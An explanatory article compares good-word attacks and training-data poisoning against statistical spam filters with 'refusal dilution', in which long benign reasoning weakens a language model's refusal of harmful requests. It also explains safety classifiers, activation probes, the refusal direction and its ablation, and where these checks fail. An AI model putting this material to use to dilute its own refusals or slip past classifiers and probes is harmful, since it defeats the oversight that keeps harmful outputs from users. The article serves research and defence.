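# What two decades of spam filtering teach about diluting refusal with benign text

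## How does a spam filter decide, and how does a language model refuse?

A spam filter is a program that sorts incoming email into spam, which is unsolicited bulk mail, and legitimate mail, called ham. Many filters learn from past mail which words tend to appear in spam and which in ham, then score each new message by the words in it. In the early 2000s, spammers found that they could lower a message's spam score by padding it with words typical of ham, which researchers call a good-word attack.

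Like spam filters, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, have to sort what they receive. The companies that run them want them to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, such as a request for help with a chemical weapon. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) reported that a long run of harmless reasoning can weaken the refusal of a harmful request, an effect they called refusal dilution. This seems similar to the old trick of adding harmless text to spam, but whether it is the same depends on how each system reaches a decision about a text.

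### Learning from labelled mail

The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing spam rules by hand before he gave up on them. Rules work well at first. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) wrote that looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly blocked only 1.2% of his good mail. The last few percent of spam were hard to catch because every tightening of the rules blocked more legitimate messages.

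So Graham derived his rules from actual mail. He took about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 good ones, broke them into tokens (mostly words, plus fragments of headers and web code) and counted how often each token occurred in each group. He used the counts to calculate the probability that a message containing a given token is spam. The code for bright red text, "ff0000", turned out to be as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term, which would not have occurred to anyone writing rules by hand. Words like "though", "tonight" and "apparently" are rare in spam, and in Graham's filter they lower a message's spam score as much as "unsubscribe" raises it.

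In a follow-up essay, *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham traced the method to two earlier papers, both given at the same conference in 1998. His version was simple, and on his own mail it missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and lost no good mail. Other programmers soon built on it, and the training sets grew quickly. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained their filters on roughly half a million messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label, which yielded just under 290,000 distinct features.

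### The sum and the threshold

The standard filter of this kind is the naive Bayes filter. It treats a message as a bag of words, throwing away order and grammar, and asks how much likelier the message is to be spam than ham. Lowd and Meek write the answer as a logarithm of odds:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid X)}{P(\text{legit}\mid X)}=\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(X_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(X_i\mid\text{legit})}$$

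Here $X$ is the message and $X_1,\dots,X_n$ are its features, usually words. The first term on the right is the prior, which measures how common spam is compared with ham before the filter processes the words. Each term in the sum is the weight of one word. A word that occurs in 2% of spam and 0.2% of ham has a ratio of 10, and the natural logarithm of 10 gives it a weight of about +2.3. A word with the opposite frequencies gets −2.3, and a word equally common in both gets zero. The filter adds the prior and the weights, and calls the message spam if the total exceeds a threshold.

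The filter is called "naive" because it assumes that, within spam and within ham, words occur independently of one another. The assumption is false because words such as "mortgage" and "rates" often appear together, so the filter partly counts the same evidence twice. But it keeps the filter simple, since each word needs only one weight, and that weight stays the same whatever words surround it. "Tonight" counts toward ham by the same amount in a note from a friend as in an advertisement for pills.

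Vakanski (2023), in *Lecture 11 AML in Spam Filtering, URL Detection, Cyber Physical Systems*, gives a toy case, which he credits to Daniel Lowd. The message reads "Cheap mortgage now!!!". The word "cheap" has a weight of 1.0, "mortgage" has 1.5, and the threshold is 1.0. The total is 2.5, so the message is spam. (The prior has disappeared because it is the same for every message, and one can fold it into the threshold.)

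Most real spam is about this one-sided, but Graham printed one message that was not. His filter used only the fifteen tokens whose probabilities were furthest from neutral. In this message, seven of them pointed towards spam, among them "madam" and "promotion". The other eight, among them "shortest" and "sorry", pointed the other way and had nothing to do with what the message was selling. On the formula's logarithmic scale, with even prior odds, the seven add about 21.5 and the eight subtract about 19.3, leaving 2.23, a spam probability of 0.9027. Graham's threshold was a probability of 0.9, or 2.20 on the same scale, so the filter only just caught the message.

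### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a harmless text that the system blocks, and a false negative is a harmful text that it lets through. Suppose a bank emails a customer about her mortgage, and the email scores 1.5 with the toy weights. At a threshold of 1.0, the filter blocks it. At a threshold of 2.0, the filter lets it through, along with any spam that scores 1.8. As long as the scores of spam and ham overlap, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

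Where to set the threshold depends on which error is worse. Graham thought losing a legitimate message was an order of magnitude worse than receiving a spam, so he doubled the counts from his good mail to make the filter more lenient. He also noticed that false positives become more dangerous as a filter improves, because people stop looking in the spam folder. But leniency also makes it easier for an attacker to get spam through. Lowd and Meek set their filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, though users' labelling mistakes inflate that figure. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were more vulnerable to good-word attacks. One would expect this, because a higher threshold leaves each blocked spam closer to it, so the attacker has to lower the score by less.

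A better filter can let through less spam without blocking more legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter. Both add up word weights and compare the sum with a threshold, but the maximum entropy filter sets its weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. At the same 10% false-positive rate, it let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes. When a company announces fewer false alarms, it may have improved its detector or merely moved the threshold.

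### What stands between a harmful request and an answer

A language model also begins by cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is everything it can draw on when it produces the next token: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any document the user has pasted in and, for models that reason at length before answering, their own working. The model computes a long list of numbers for each token, called its activations, and revises the list through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention moves information between tokens by updating each token's activations with a weighted average of information from that token and earlier ones. The model calculates these weights anew for each text, whereas naive Bayes gives "mortgage" the same value, 1.5, whatever words surround it. The weights in each average add up to one, so giving some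 tokens more weight leaves less for the rest.

Developers build the first protection into the model itself. After a model has learned to predict text, they train it further to follow instructions and to decline harmful ones. Refusal is therefore a learned behavior of the same network that writes the answers, with no separate set of rules. An input called a jailbreak can get a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that current refusal training is not robust enough to rely on alone.

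A safety classifier is a separate model that checks whether a prompt or an answer is harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) used one classifier to check prompts going into Anthropic's Claude and another to check the answers coming out. This raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from ordinary traffic. The second classifier processed answers without their prompts, so it could miss harmful answers written in coded language. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that checks the answer together with the prompt. Paid testers found 2 serious holes in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. That is about half the rate, but the comparison is uncertain because testers found only two holes in the newer design.

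Reading everything with a second large model takes a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this with a cascade, in which a first stage that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes only what looks suspicious, about 10% in one version, to a more careful second stage. The cascade also eases the trade-off between false alarms and misses. A false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so the first stage can use a low threshold. The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

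Its first stage was an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations. The model has computed these anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the bill. Kramár and colleagues, working on requests for help with cyberattacks, got accuracy comparable to that of a full language model acting as classifier at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google has since put probes into Gemini. The simplest design gives every token a score and takes the mean:

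$$f(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j$$

where $x_j$ holds the activations at token $j$, $w$ is a set of learned weights and $n$ is the length of the text. If the result passes a threshold, the system steps in. Anyone who has just looked at naive Bayes will recognise the shape. There are two differences. The activations already reflect each token's surroundings, which word counts never do, and the probe averages where the spam filter adds.

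A more recent layer has the model review its own conversations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude writes a short safety assessment after each response. On Claude Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% is measured against the classifier's labels, so it doesn't reflect harmful conversations that both the classifier and the assessments missed.

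All these detectors have thresholds, and their operators face Graham's choice. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the classifiers cautiously and accepted that they would catch some harmless requests. The classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions. Anthropic also made false positives less disruptive by sending flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them outright. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the next version's biology safeguards fire 85% less often on benign elementary and medical questions, and that users of Anthropic's coding tool can expect around 60% fewer interventions from the cybersecurity safeguards. Some of the reduction in cybersecurity interventions comes from a change of policy, since Fable 5.1 is allowed to search for software vulnerabilities and the earlier safeguards were stricter about that.

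### The refusal direction

Classifiers and probes are added around the model or on top of it. How the model itself refuses is harder to explain. Most later work on this question starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024), which studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found in each one a single direction in the activations on which refusal depends.

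A token's activations at a given layer are a list of thousands of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find the direction, researchers feed the model a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, average the activations for each set, and subtract:

$$r=\bar{x}_{\text{harmful}}-\bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Researchers can then gauge refusal by how far a new activation extends along $r$. That alone would show only a correlation, and correlated directions are easy to find in spaces this large. Interventions give stronger evidence. When researchers erase the part of the activations that lies along $r$, the model largely stops refusing harmful instructions, and when they add $r$ to the activations on harmless instructions, it refuses those.

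Zhao and colleagues repeated both experiments on Qwen3-14B, an open model that reasons before it answers. Removing the direction raised compliance with harmful instructions from 11% to 91%, and adding it lowered compliance with harmless instructions from 94% to 1%. They had searched the model for the spot where removal weakened refusal most, and the figures come from intervening there. Such an intervention requires access to the model's internals, while an ordinary user can only send text.

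Later research suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer, and many of these directions differed widely. With the safety direction removed, the model still declined 30 to 50% of the requests that were vague or beyond its abilities. Yet pushing the model along any of the eleven had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) finds somewhat more separation in one model, where disabling the internal features tied to one category of refusal selectively reduced refusals in that category.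 *Minionese* (2026), in a review of this work, cites evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the activations still mark the request as harmful, which would leave a signal that a probe could detect.

For safety refusals, at least, a single direction inside the model is still a usable measure of refusal. Joad and colleagues found that strengthening refusal inside a model reduces false negatives but increases false positives, just as lowering a spam filter's threshold does. Both systems combine evidence from the whole text into something close to a single quantity, and its size determines the decision. In a spam filter, innocent words lower that quantity because they enter the same sum as "cheap" and "mortgage" with the opposite sign. A language model weighs its tokens by attention, in context, and has no fixed list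 of good words to exploit, so it is less clear whether harmless text can outweigh harmful text there too.

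## Why does adding innocent words get spam past a filter?

The earlier example, "Cheap mortgage now!!!", scores 2.5, above the threshold of 1.0. If a spammer appends two words that weigh −1.0 each, the total falls to 0.5 and the filter delivers the message. The advertisement is unchanged, and a reader will ignore the extra words, but they lower the score because Naive Bayes adds up the weights of every word in the message.

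The same sum tells the spammer how much padding he needs. To get a message with score $s$ under a threshold $t$, using words with an average weight of $-w$, he has to add about

$$k=\frac{s-t}{w}$$

of them. For the mortgage message $s-t$ is 1.5, so 15 words will do if they weigh −0.1 each, and 150 if they weigh −0.01. Extra length costs him little. What he lacks is the filter's list of weights, and the early history of the good-word attack is mostly a history of ways to work out which words are good.

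### Random words and common words

*So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) describes crude early attempts, in which spammers padded their messages with random dictionary words or an excerpt from a book or news story. Graham's filter still caught over 99.7% of his spam. Random words were about as likely to appear in spam as in good mail, and most had never appeared in either, so the filter treated them as nearly neutral. The pasted news looked little like either spam or Graham's good mail. Since the filter used only the fifteen most extreme tokens in a message, it would mostly have left neutral padding out of the calculation.

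It also helped that the filter was his own. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, quotes Graham's earlier argument that the really useful words are the names of a person's friends and the terms she uses at work, which differ for every recipient and which spammers can't know. Montanaro (2004), in the mailing-list post *spam classification breaker*, pointed out that a spammer could collect such words from the target's own web pages and old posts. That might be worthwhile for one valuable target, but it is a lot of work for a business that mails millions of people. A large mail provider, though, may train one filter for everybody, so a word that gets spam past the filter for one user works for all of them. Lowd and Meek trained a shared filter because each Hotmail user had labelled too few messages to support a personal one.

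By January 2004, gibberish padding was becoming a common ingredient of spam, according to Delio (2004) in *Random Acts of Spamness*, which printed a sample that began "Daphnia blue-crested fish cattle". People disagreed about whether padding helped spammers, and Graham-Cumming noticed that companies' answers favored their own products. Two companies that sold other kinds of filter said padding beat Bayesian filters, while a company that sold a Bayesian filter said it had little effect. In a test he presented in 2004, Graham-Cumming added random words to a short spam message, and 0.04% of the padded copies got through.

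That same year Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tried a better guess at which words to add. They added between 10 and 400 words to a short advertisement for an anti-spyware program, making 1,000 versions for each number of added words. The words came from a dictionary in one series and from a list of common English words, minus the spammy ones, in the other. They trained two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, on mail from public collections, then ran every version through both.

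SpamBayes sorts mail into spam, ham and "unsure". With 100 common words added, it classified 943 of the 1,000 versions as ham. With 100 dictionary words, it classified none as ham and 978 as unsure. With 400 dictionary words, it classified 858 as ham. After Wittel and Wu added the original advertisement to the training mail, SpamBayes still accepted 735 versions with 100 common words and all of them with 200. They remarked that SpamBayes was working exactly as designed by accepting messages with many good features and few bad ones.

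CRM114 caught every version, and adding common words pushed its scores further towards spam. This filter looks at sequences of words as well as single words, and a jumble of common words contains few innocent phrases. Wittel and Wu suspected that the jumble also contained sequences the filter had learned to associate with spam.

A critic might put limited weight on the SpamBayes numbers if they stood alone. Graham-Cumming reports the criticism that the test messages had almost no header information, which most Bayesian filters use heavily and which padding in the body doesn't change. The experiment also used only one advertisement. The partial success of dictionary words contradicts Graham-Cumming's 0.04% figure, and Wittel and Wu attribute the discrepancy to different training mail or different scoring.

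### What makes a word good

A year later, Lowd and Meek asked how many words it takes to hide typical spam, rather than one chosen message. They tested their naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters on 10,000 Hotmail messages that were newer than the training mail and came from other users. They set the thresholds to block 10% of legitimate mail and rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam scored exactly 1 above the threshold. On this scale, a word that weighs −0.01 moves the median spam 1% of the way to the threshold, and any set of words whose weights add up to −1 gets half of the blocked spam through.

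Random dictionary words backfired because the average one had a positive weight in both filters, so adding them generally moved a message further from the inbox. About 132 of them would raise a message's score by a full unit in the naive Bayes filter, doubling the distance that the median spam has to fall. In the maximum entropy filter it would take 555. Following Graham-Cumming, Lowd and Meek blame the spammers' own habits. The gibberish that Delio printed, for example, includes "Beaverwood". Hardly anyone writes that word to a colleague, so a filter that encounters it probably does so in padded spam and learns it as a sign of spam. Zdziarski (2004), in *spam with anti-bayesian parts*, had similarly told another mailing list that random words still fooled badly written filters but made spam easier for better ones to recognise.

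Common English words worked better, but not well enough to be practical. Lowd and Meek used frequency lists from Reuters news stories, written British English, spoken British English and Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Getting the median spam message past the filter took 845 to 2,110 added words, depending on the list and the filter. Spam is written in English too, so most common words appear in it about as often as in legitimate mail, and the filters give them weights close to zero.

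Lowd and Meek successfully guessed which words to add by ranking words by how often they occur in ordinary English relative to spam, then using the top of the ranking. Adding 112 of these words was enough to get the median spam past a naive Bayes filter, and 149 were enough for a maximum entropy filter. The ranking works because it approximates how naive Bayes sets its weights, with ordinary English standing in for legitimate mail. Anyone can collect spam, and Lowd and Meek took theirs from a public archive. Legitimate mail is private, but news stories were a decent substitute.

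Those two figures slightly understate how many words an attacker is likely to need, because each is the best result from four lists, and an attacker who can't test his words can't know which list is best. Beating naive Bayes took 112 Reuters words, but beating maximum entropy took 735. With Usenet words, maximum entropy took 149 and naive Bayes took 257, the most that any of the four lists needed against naive Bayes. A spammer who guesses should therefore expect to add from about a hundred to several hundred words.

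### Guessing and querying

Graham-Cumming calls an attack passive when the spammer gets no feedback from the filter, and active when the spammer does. After random words failed in a passive attack, he tried an active one. He sent 10,000 padded messages to a single user, each with a web bug, a remote image that loads from the sender's server when someone opens the message and so reveals that it arrived. He then trained a second Bayesian filter on the results, and it identified a small set of words that could get spam past the user's filter.

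This is a slow way to learn, since a spammer whose messages are all blocked finds out almost nothing. Lowd and Meek described a more efficient method for an attacker with an account behind the filter. They changed a legitimate message into a spam message, word by word, until the filter classified it as spam. The last two versions differed by one word and fell on either side of the filter's threshold.

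The method works because the attacker starts with a message that scores close to the filter's threshold. The filter gives only a yes or a no, so adding one good word to a message far above the threshold changes nothing the attacker can observe. If the message is barely blocked, one good word can get it through, and the new verdict shows the attacker that the word is good. Lowd and Meek tested dictionary words this way until they had a list of good ones. A longer procedure finds the best words by adding a spammy word to the barely blocked message and checking which good words still get it through.

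The table shows how many words were needed to get half of the blocked spam through and how many test messages it took to find those words.

| How the attacker finds words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing, with the best word list | 112 words, no queries | 149 words, no queries |
| Querying for any good words | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
| Querying for the best words | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |

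An attacker gets most of the benefit early. Against naive Bayes, the last step takes twenty times as many queries and cuts the padding by half. Whether the extra queries are worthwhile depends on how much mail the filter protects. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get ten million spams delivered, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Wittel and Wu had similarly noted that filters shared by a whole organisation are easier to attack because the attacker benefits many times from the same effort.

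The word counts in the table are calculations from the weights. Lowd and Meek also padded actual spam, adding words one at a time from a list of 1,000 and giving up on a message after 100. With any good words, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% less spam than before, and with the best words 87% less. The maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less in both cases. (Retraining on padded spam repaired the damage.)

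Graham-Cumming considered active attacks trivial to defeat, because a mail system can stop loading remote images and stop sending delivery errors. Those changes would work against a spammer who sends test messages to strangers, but not against one who opens an account with the provider and checks his own inbox, which is roughly the access that Lowd and Meek assumed. Lowd and Meek also considered a filter designed to give the wrong answer sometimes. An attacker can repeat each test and average the answers, while ordinary users have to put up with the extra mistakes.

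### Why the more accurate filter was easier to query

The maximum entropy filter caught more ordinary spam than naive Bayes, but an attacker who could query it needed to add about a third as many words to get spam through.

This happens because the two filters spread their weights differently. The average good word weighs almost the same in both, −0.024 in naive Bayes and −0.023 in maximum entropy, but the extremes differ widely. The most innocent feature in the naive Bayes filter weighs −0.13, so an attacker needs at least eight words to hide the median spam. In the maximum entropy filter it weighs −0.63, and two words near that extreme would be enough. An attacker who can query the filter can search for these heaviest words. One who guesses mostly gets middling words and gains little from the extremes, which fits the finding that guessing was, if anything, slightly harder against maximum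 entropy.

Those heavily weighted words are probably also part of what makes the filter accurate. Maximum entropy, unlike naive Bayes, can give a lot of weight to a word that settles many doubtful cases. This works well as long as nobody is choosing words to get past the filter.

Lowd and Meek tested the explanation by training another maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. Attackers then needed 60 to 100% more words and up to three times as many queries, so the size of the weights does matter. But the new filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes, and an even stronger penalty would have made it less accurate on ordinary mail. A filter's accuracy on ordinary mail is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist an attacker who can query it.

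### Passages of real mail

An attacker can also paste in somebody's real correspondence, which is full of good words, without having to search for them. Webb, Chitti and Pu (2006), in *An experimental evaluation of spam filter performance and robustness against attack*, tested this on about half a million spam messages and a similar number of legitimate ones. Pu, Webb and colleagues (2006), in *Towards the Integration of Diverse Spam Filtering Techniques*, call this camouflage.

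Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) report in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* that Webb and colleagues' experiment used four filters: naive Bayes, a support vector machine (which looks for the boundary that best separates spam from legitimate mail), LogitBoost (which combines many simple rules) and SpamProbe (which scores phrases as well as single words). On ordinary mail, each reached an accuracy as high as 98%. On spam mixed with portions of legitimate messages, accuracy fell to between 50% and 75%. Some mixtures contained twice as much spam as legitimate text, and others the reverse. Training the filters on such mixtures improved the results.

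SpamProbe and CRM114 both look at phrases. Wittel and Wu couldn't get a single message past CRM114 by adding isolated common words. But a passage of real mail contains whole phrases, so a filter that scores phrases finds innocent ones there too.

Graham saw spammers paste in whole passages and fail, probably because of where the passages came from. They used books and news, which resembled neither spam nor his mail. Webb and colleagues used email, and their filters had learned what legitimate mail looks like from the messages of many different people. A working spammer would have less legitimate mail to draw on than they did, so the experiment may overstate what he could achieve.

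Newer filters use neural networks, which don't simply add up one fixed weight per word, but they are still vulnerable to the attack, to very different degrees. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) trained six of these filters on mail that included messages from employees of the energy company Enron, then added a legitimate sentence to each spam message. The share of missed spam rose from 1.1% to 18% in a basic network with no mechanism for word order, from 5% to 16% in DistilBERT (a small pre-trained language model), and only from 1.2% to 2.8% in a network that reads the words in sequence.

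They also added a spam sentence to legitimate mail. This raised the share of legitimate messages wrongly blocked by one of the six, a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), from 3% to 85%. The same network missed only 5% of spam when a legitimate sentence was added. In naive Bayes, weights of +1 and −1 cancel exactly in either kind of message, but this network had learned to give a bit of spam in a good message far more weight than a bit of good text in spam. That makes it harder to get spam past it by adding innocent text, but it also produces many false positives when people quote advertisements.

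Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, report a much larger effect. They built filters from two older language models, GPT-2 and BERT, and added good words found by attacking a different filter. The filters missed 100% of spam when the words came at the start of the message and between 27% and 53% when they came after the first sentence. When the words came at the end, the filters missed hardly more than they did without an attack. Tang and Li attribute this pattern to the way language models use early text to interpret what follows.

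A sceptical reader would doubt that this explanation is needed, because the filters processed only the first 32 tokens of each message. Eleven rare names can fill most of that space, since a tokenizer breaks each one into several tokens. Padding at the start would then push the advertisement past the limit, and padding at the end would itself fall past the limit unless the message was very short. Such displacement gets spam delivered, but it differs from dilution, where the filter processes the incriminating words and other words outweigh them.

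### Padding that reads like ordinary prose

A defender might try to detect the padding itself, since it has to be somewhere in the message. Nonsense padding such as "blue-crested fish cattle" is not hard to spot. Graham suggested in 2003 that a filter could quickly estimate, using statistics, whether a text is grammatical and ignore the parts that aren't.

Lowd and Meek also considered this defence and saw why it wouldn't last. An attacker with a list of good words can search the web for paragraphs that contain many of them, or have a language model write sentences around them. The detector then has to classify a sensible paragraph about, say, a meeting next Tuesday. The paragraph can be identical whether someone wrote it because there is a meeting on Tuesday or because "meeting" and "Tuesday" have negative weights. Tang and Li tried this on a small scale, turning their eleven words into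 one grammatical sentence about a group of people collaborating on a project. The sentence worked about as well as the loose words, and in some positions better.

For a long time, the difficulty of rewriting spam in innocent language gave filters some protection. Graham believed such rewriting was the only trick likely to succeed, but he doubted that many spammers could manage it. A spammer selling mortgages would have to avoid "refinance", "lenders" and "mortgage", along with any euphemism that filters had already learned from earlier spam. Spammers' software could insert or misspell words but couldn't rewrite a sales pitch, which Graham said "would take AI".

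Language models now do this for almost no money. They can lower the filter's sum both by writing plausible padding, which adds negative weights, and by rewording the pitch, which removes positive ones. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* cites an experiment in which detection by Gmail's spam filter, SpamAssassin and the commercial filter Proofpoint dropped substantially after a language model had rephrased the messages. Phishing emails pose as mail from a trusted sender to obtain passwords or money. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that those written by language models were closer in wording to legitimate mail than older phishing emails were. A filter based on wording would have trouble with this similarity, though the similarity alone doesn't prove that a message will get through.

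Hotoğlu and colleagues had GPT-3.5, now an old model, write 500 spam messages and 500 legitimate ones. DistilBERT classified 71% of them correctly, and each of the other five filters got fewer than half right, which is worse than chance. The filters had learned from mail about two decades old, and the cues they had picked up evidently misled them on machine-written text, so clever spam can't be the whole reason they did badly.

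Graham was also optimistic because he thought toned-down spam wouldn't sell. He believed the people who respond to spam need capital letters and exclamation marks, so a spammer who used neutral language to get past the filter would lose customers. That may be true of spam selling pills and mortgages, but when a phishing email poses as a routine note from the accounts department, the wording that gets it past the filter also persuades the reader.

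## Can attackers corrupt what a filter learns?

A good-word attack changes only the message. An attacker can also try to change the filter, by sending mail that corrupts what it learns the next time it is trained. Researchers call this second attack poisoning, but much of the spam literature used "Bayesian poisoning" for both, even though they can have opposite effects. Padding that gets a message past the filter can, once the filter has learned from it, make the filter catch similar messages later and block real mail too.

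### How innocent words become suspicious

Suppose the word "meeting" occurs in 2% of a user's ham and 0.2% of her spam. A naive Bayes filter gives it a weight of −2.3. Spammers then pad their messages with common words until "meeting" occurs in 10% of her spam. She marks these messages as spam, and the filter updates its counts. The word is now five times as common in spam as in ham, so its weight becomes +1.6. A colleague's email about a meeting used to get 2.3 points towards the inbox for that word, and now it gets 1.6 points towards the spam folder. Other common words in his email have shifted in the same way, even though she labelled every message correctly.

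In *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (2004), Stern, Mason and Shepherd measured how much a filter suffers when the spam it learns from is padded with common words. They used a public collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. To every spam message they added words picked at random from the 1,000 most common in English, 100 in the body and two in the subject line. They then trained naive Bayes filters on part of the collection and tested them on the rest. Precision, the share of blocked messages that really are spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1% in a filter that used every word, and from 94.5% to 84.5% in one that ignored uninformative words.

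The percentages work out to about 235 legitimate messages blocked by the first filter, up from about 87, and about 88 blocked by the second, up from about 28, so each lost roughly three times as much good mail as before. Both also caught all of the padded spam, whereas without the padding they had missed 0.4%. Lowd and Meek found that retraining on padded spam restored a filter's ability to catch it, but the experiment by Stern and colleagues suggests that such retraining can also make a filter block a lot of legitimate mail.

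### What spammers tried

This kind of poisoning delivers no spam by itself. A spammer gains only if the filter blocks so much real mail that people switch it off, and then his competitors gain too. Stern and colleagues compared this to a prisoner's dilemma. The attack would require all the biggest spammers to pad their mail, and all would profit if it worked, but any who stopped would get more messages through. A filter that had already learned from plenty of clean mail would also change slowly.

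Postini, which sold a rival kind of filter, warned that users who reported padded spam would cause false positives. Graham-Cumming reviewed the evidence in 2006. He reported the precision losses as drops from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%, and concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". A 2004 talk by SpamAssassin developers had listed poisoning as an attack that works, but the talk cited the same experiment.

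In that experiment, all the spam carried padding from a well-chosen list. The gibberish that many spammers used would have done less harm, since a filter that learns to treat "Beaverwood" as a sign of spam rarely blocks real mail as a result. Mason (2008) wrote in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, that he hadn't seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since he and his colleagues described them.

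Graham-Cumming also tried to poison a filter into letting spam through. A naive Bayes filter estimates how common a word such as "mortgage" is in spam by dividing the word's count in spam by the total amount of spam, so a flood of spam without the word makes it look less typical of spam. He sent his filter spam messages that each contained a single string of random letters, and let it retrain on its own classifications. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered. Deleting rarely seen words from the filter's records would stop the attack.

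At Gmail, spammers attacked the training labels. Gmail learns partly from users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam", as Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain in *The War Against Spam*. Many people rarely click either button. If fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, careless sampling can put most of it into the training data as legitimate mail, even without an attacker. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to skew Gmail's filter by reporting masses of spam as "not spam", but gives no figure for how far they moved the filter. These attempts show that some spammers thought poisoning was worth the trouble when they could supply false labels, which Stern's attack didn't need.

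### One percent of the training mail

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker could do serious damage with far fewer messages. They assumed that he could write the body of an email but not choose its headers, and that the victim would correctly label everything he sent as spam. They attacked SpamBayes, which they had trained on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection that included Enron employees' mail.

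In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails that contain a whole dictionary. When 101 such emails, each containing a list of 90,000 words from Usenet, made up about 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. An ordinary English dictionary was less effective because it lacked the slang and misspellings that people use in email.

The way SpamBayes scores a word explains why so few messages were enough:

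$$\text{score}(w)=\frac{s(w)}{s(w)+h(w)}$$

Here $s(w)$ is the fraction of spam messages in the training mail that contain the word $w$, and $h(w)$ is the same fraction for ham. A score near 0 means ham and a score near 1 means spam. Take a word that occurs in 5 of 5,000 ham messages and in no spam, so that it scores 0. After 101 dictionary emails, it scores 0.95. A common word that occurs in 1,000 ham messages and 500 spam messages moves only from 0.33 to 0.37. (SpamBayes also pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards a neutral value, which softens the effect.)

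The attack therefore does the most damage to rare words. Graham had relied on these words to protect his filter because spammers couldn't guess which ones a person used. An attacker who sends the entire dictionary doesn't need to guess, although the dictionary may not include a friend's unusual surname.

"One percent" makes the attack sound smaller than it is. When the Usenet version made up 2% of the messages, its messages contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. Mason suggested limiting how many tokens the filter learns from any one message, which would remove most of the attack's effect.

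A focused attack needs much less text. Suppose a company wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer. It sends the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and employees, and the filter learns to block mail containing those words. Nelson and colleagues tried this with 300 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target email, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. The experiment used only 20 target emails, so these percentages are rough. A follow-up, *Misleading learners* (2009), added an attack that gets spam into the inbox.

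### Testing the mail before learning from it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, which checks whether a message would make the filter worse. It trains a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the candidate, and compares the two versions on 50 other messages. It repeats this five times with different samples. Each dictionary email reduced the number of ham messages the small filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cutoff between these values rejected every dictionary email and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

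The same check couldn't distinguish focused attacks from ordinary spam. A focused attack targets one future email, and the 50 test messages are unlikely to include anything like that email. A defender could add examples of the mail he most wants to protect, but he would have to anticipate what the attacker wants to block.

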